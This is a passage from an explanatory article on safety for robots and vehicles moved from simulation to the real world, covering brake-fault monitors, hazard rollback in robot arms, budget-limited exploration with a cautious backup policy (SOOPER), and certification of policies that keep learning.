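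Detecting this during an emergency stop from 8.86 m/s doesn't help, because the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can. It has to test its brakes earlier, at a speed where a long stop is harmless. From 2 m/s, it needs only 0.68 m to stop, even on that floor.

The monitor must also measure something that the fault changes. Once the brakes of the car with the 0.3 s delay engage, they slow it at the normal rate for f = 0.6, so a monitor that estimates friction from that rate would miss the delay. Comparing predicted and actual speed from the moment of the brake command would reveal it, because every simulated car loses at least 1.2 m/s during those 0.3 seconds and the real one loses none.

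A system that detects a hazard also needs a safe way to respond. *SafeLoop* (2026) monitors robot arms that follow visual and verbal instructions. When it predicts a hazard, it returns the arm to an earlier safe position and lets the policy try again. In 25 runs on each of three physical tasks (folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer), it reduced hazards by about 78% without lowering the success rate. The component that decides when to go back was transferred from simulation unchanged, but the risk predictor needed additional training on labelled real images. This response would not work for a vehicle that has started to skid, because the vehicle cannot return to an earlier position.

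### Learning safely after deployment

A policy can also keep learning on the real system if something limits the risk. SOOPER, the algorithm from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, explores with one policy and keeps a cautious one as a backup. Before each action, it adds the cost incurred so far in the run to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the cautious policy takes over after that action. If the sum is below the budget, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy acts.

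For example, with a budget of 5, a cost so far of 2 and an estimated remaining cost of 2.5, the total is 4.5 and the exploring policy may continue. If the cost so far rises to 2.8 and the estimate stays the same, the total is 5.3 and the cautious policy takes over. The pessimistic estimate of remaining cost comes from a model learned from real data, with an extra cost added wherever the model is uncertain. This resembles SPiDR's penalty, but the uncertainty shrinks as the robot gathers experience, so exploration can extend further. Practice runs in the learned model end whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, so the exploring policy learns to avoid triggering it where that increases reward.

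The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the expected cost stays within budget in every episode, including those at the start of learning. It assumes that the cautious policy is safe for every model in an initial set, and that this set contains the real dynamics. When the policy comes from a simulator, the set consists of all dynamics within a stated distance of the simulator's, so the guarantee again requires a known limit on the sim-to-real gap. Ni and Kamgarpour, whose method also mixes a safe policy with less cautious ones, likewise leave systems outside the training distribution to future work.

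Continued learning also complicates certification, because an updated policy is no longer the one that passed the test. Each update needs either its own test, as in Dejavu, or a guarantee that covers the learning process, as in SOOPER. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) examines a less formal safeguard, which keeps the updated policy close to the one trained on randomized simulators while optimizing for safety. Staying close to the original policy can keep the updated one safe only to the extent that the original was safe on the real machine.

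Learning under strict safety rules may also stop too early. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers systems with unknown transition probabilities and no adjustable simulator. In such systems, an action may look dangerous only because the agent has rarely tried it, and the agent must try it more to find out that it is safe. The paper accepts that some safety violations may be unavoidable while the agent learns.
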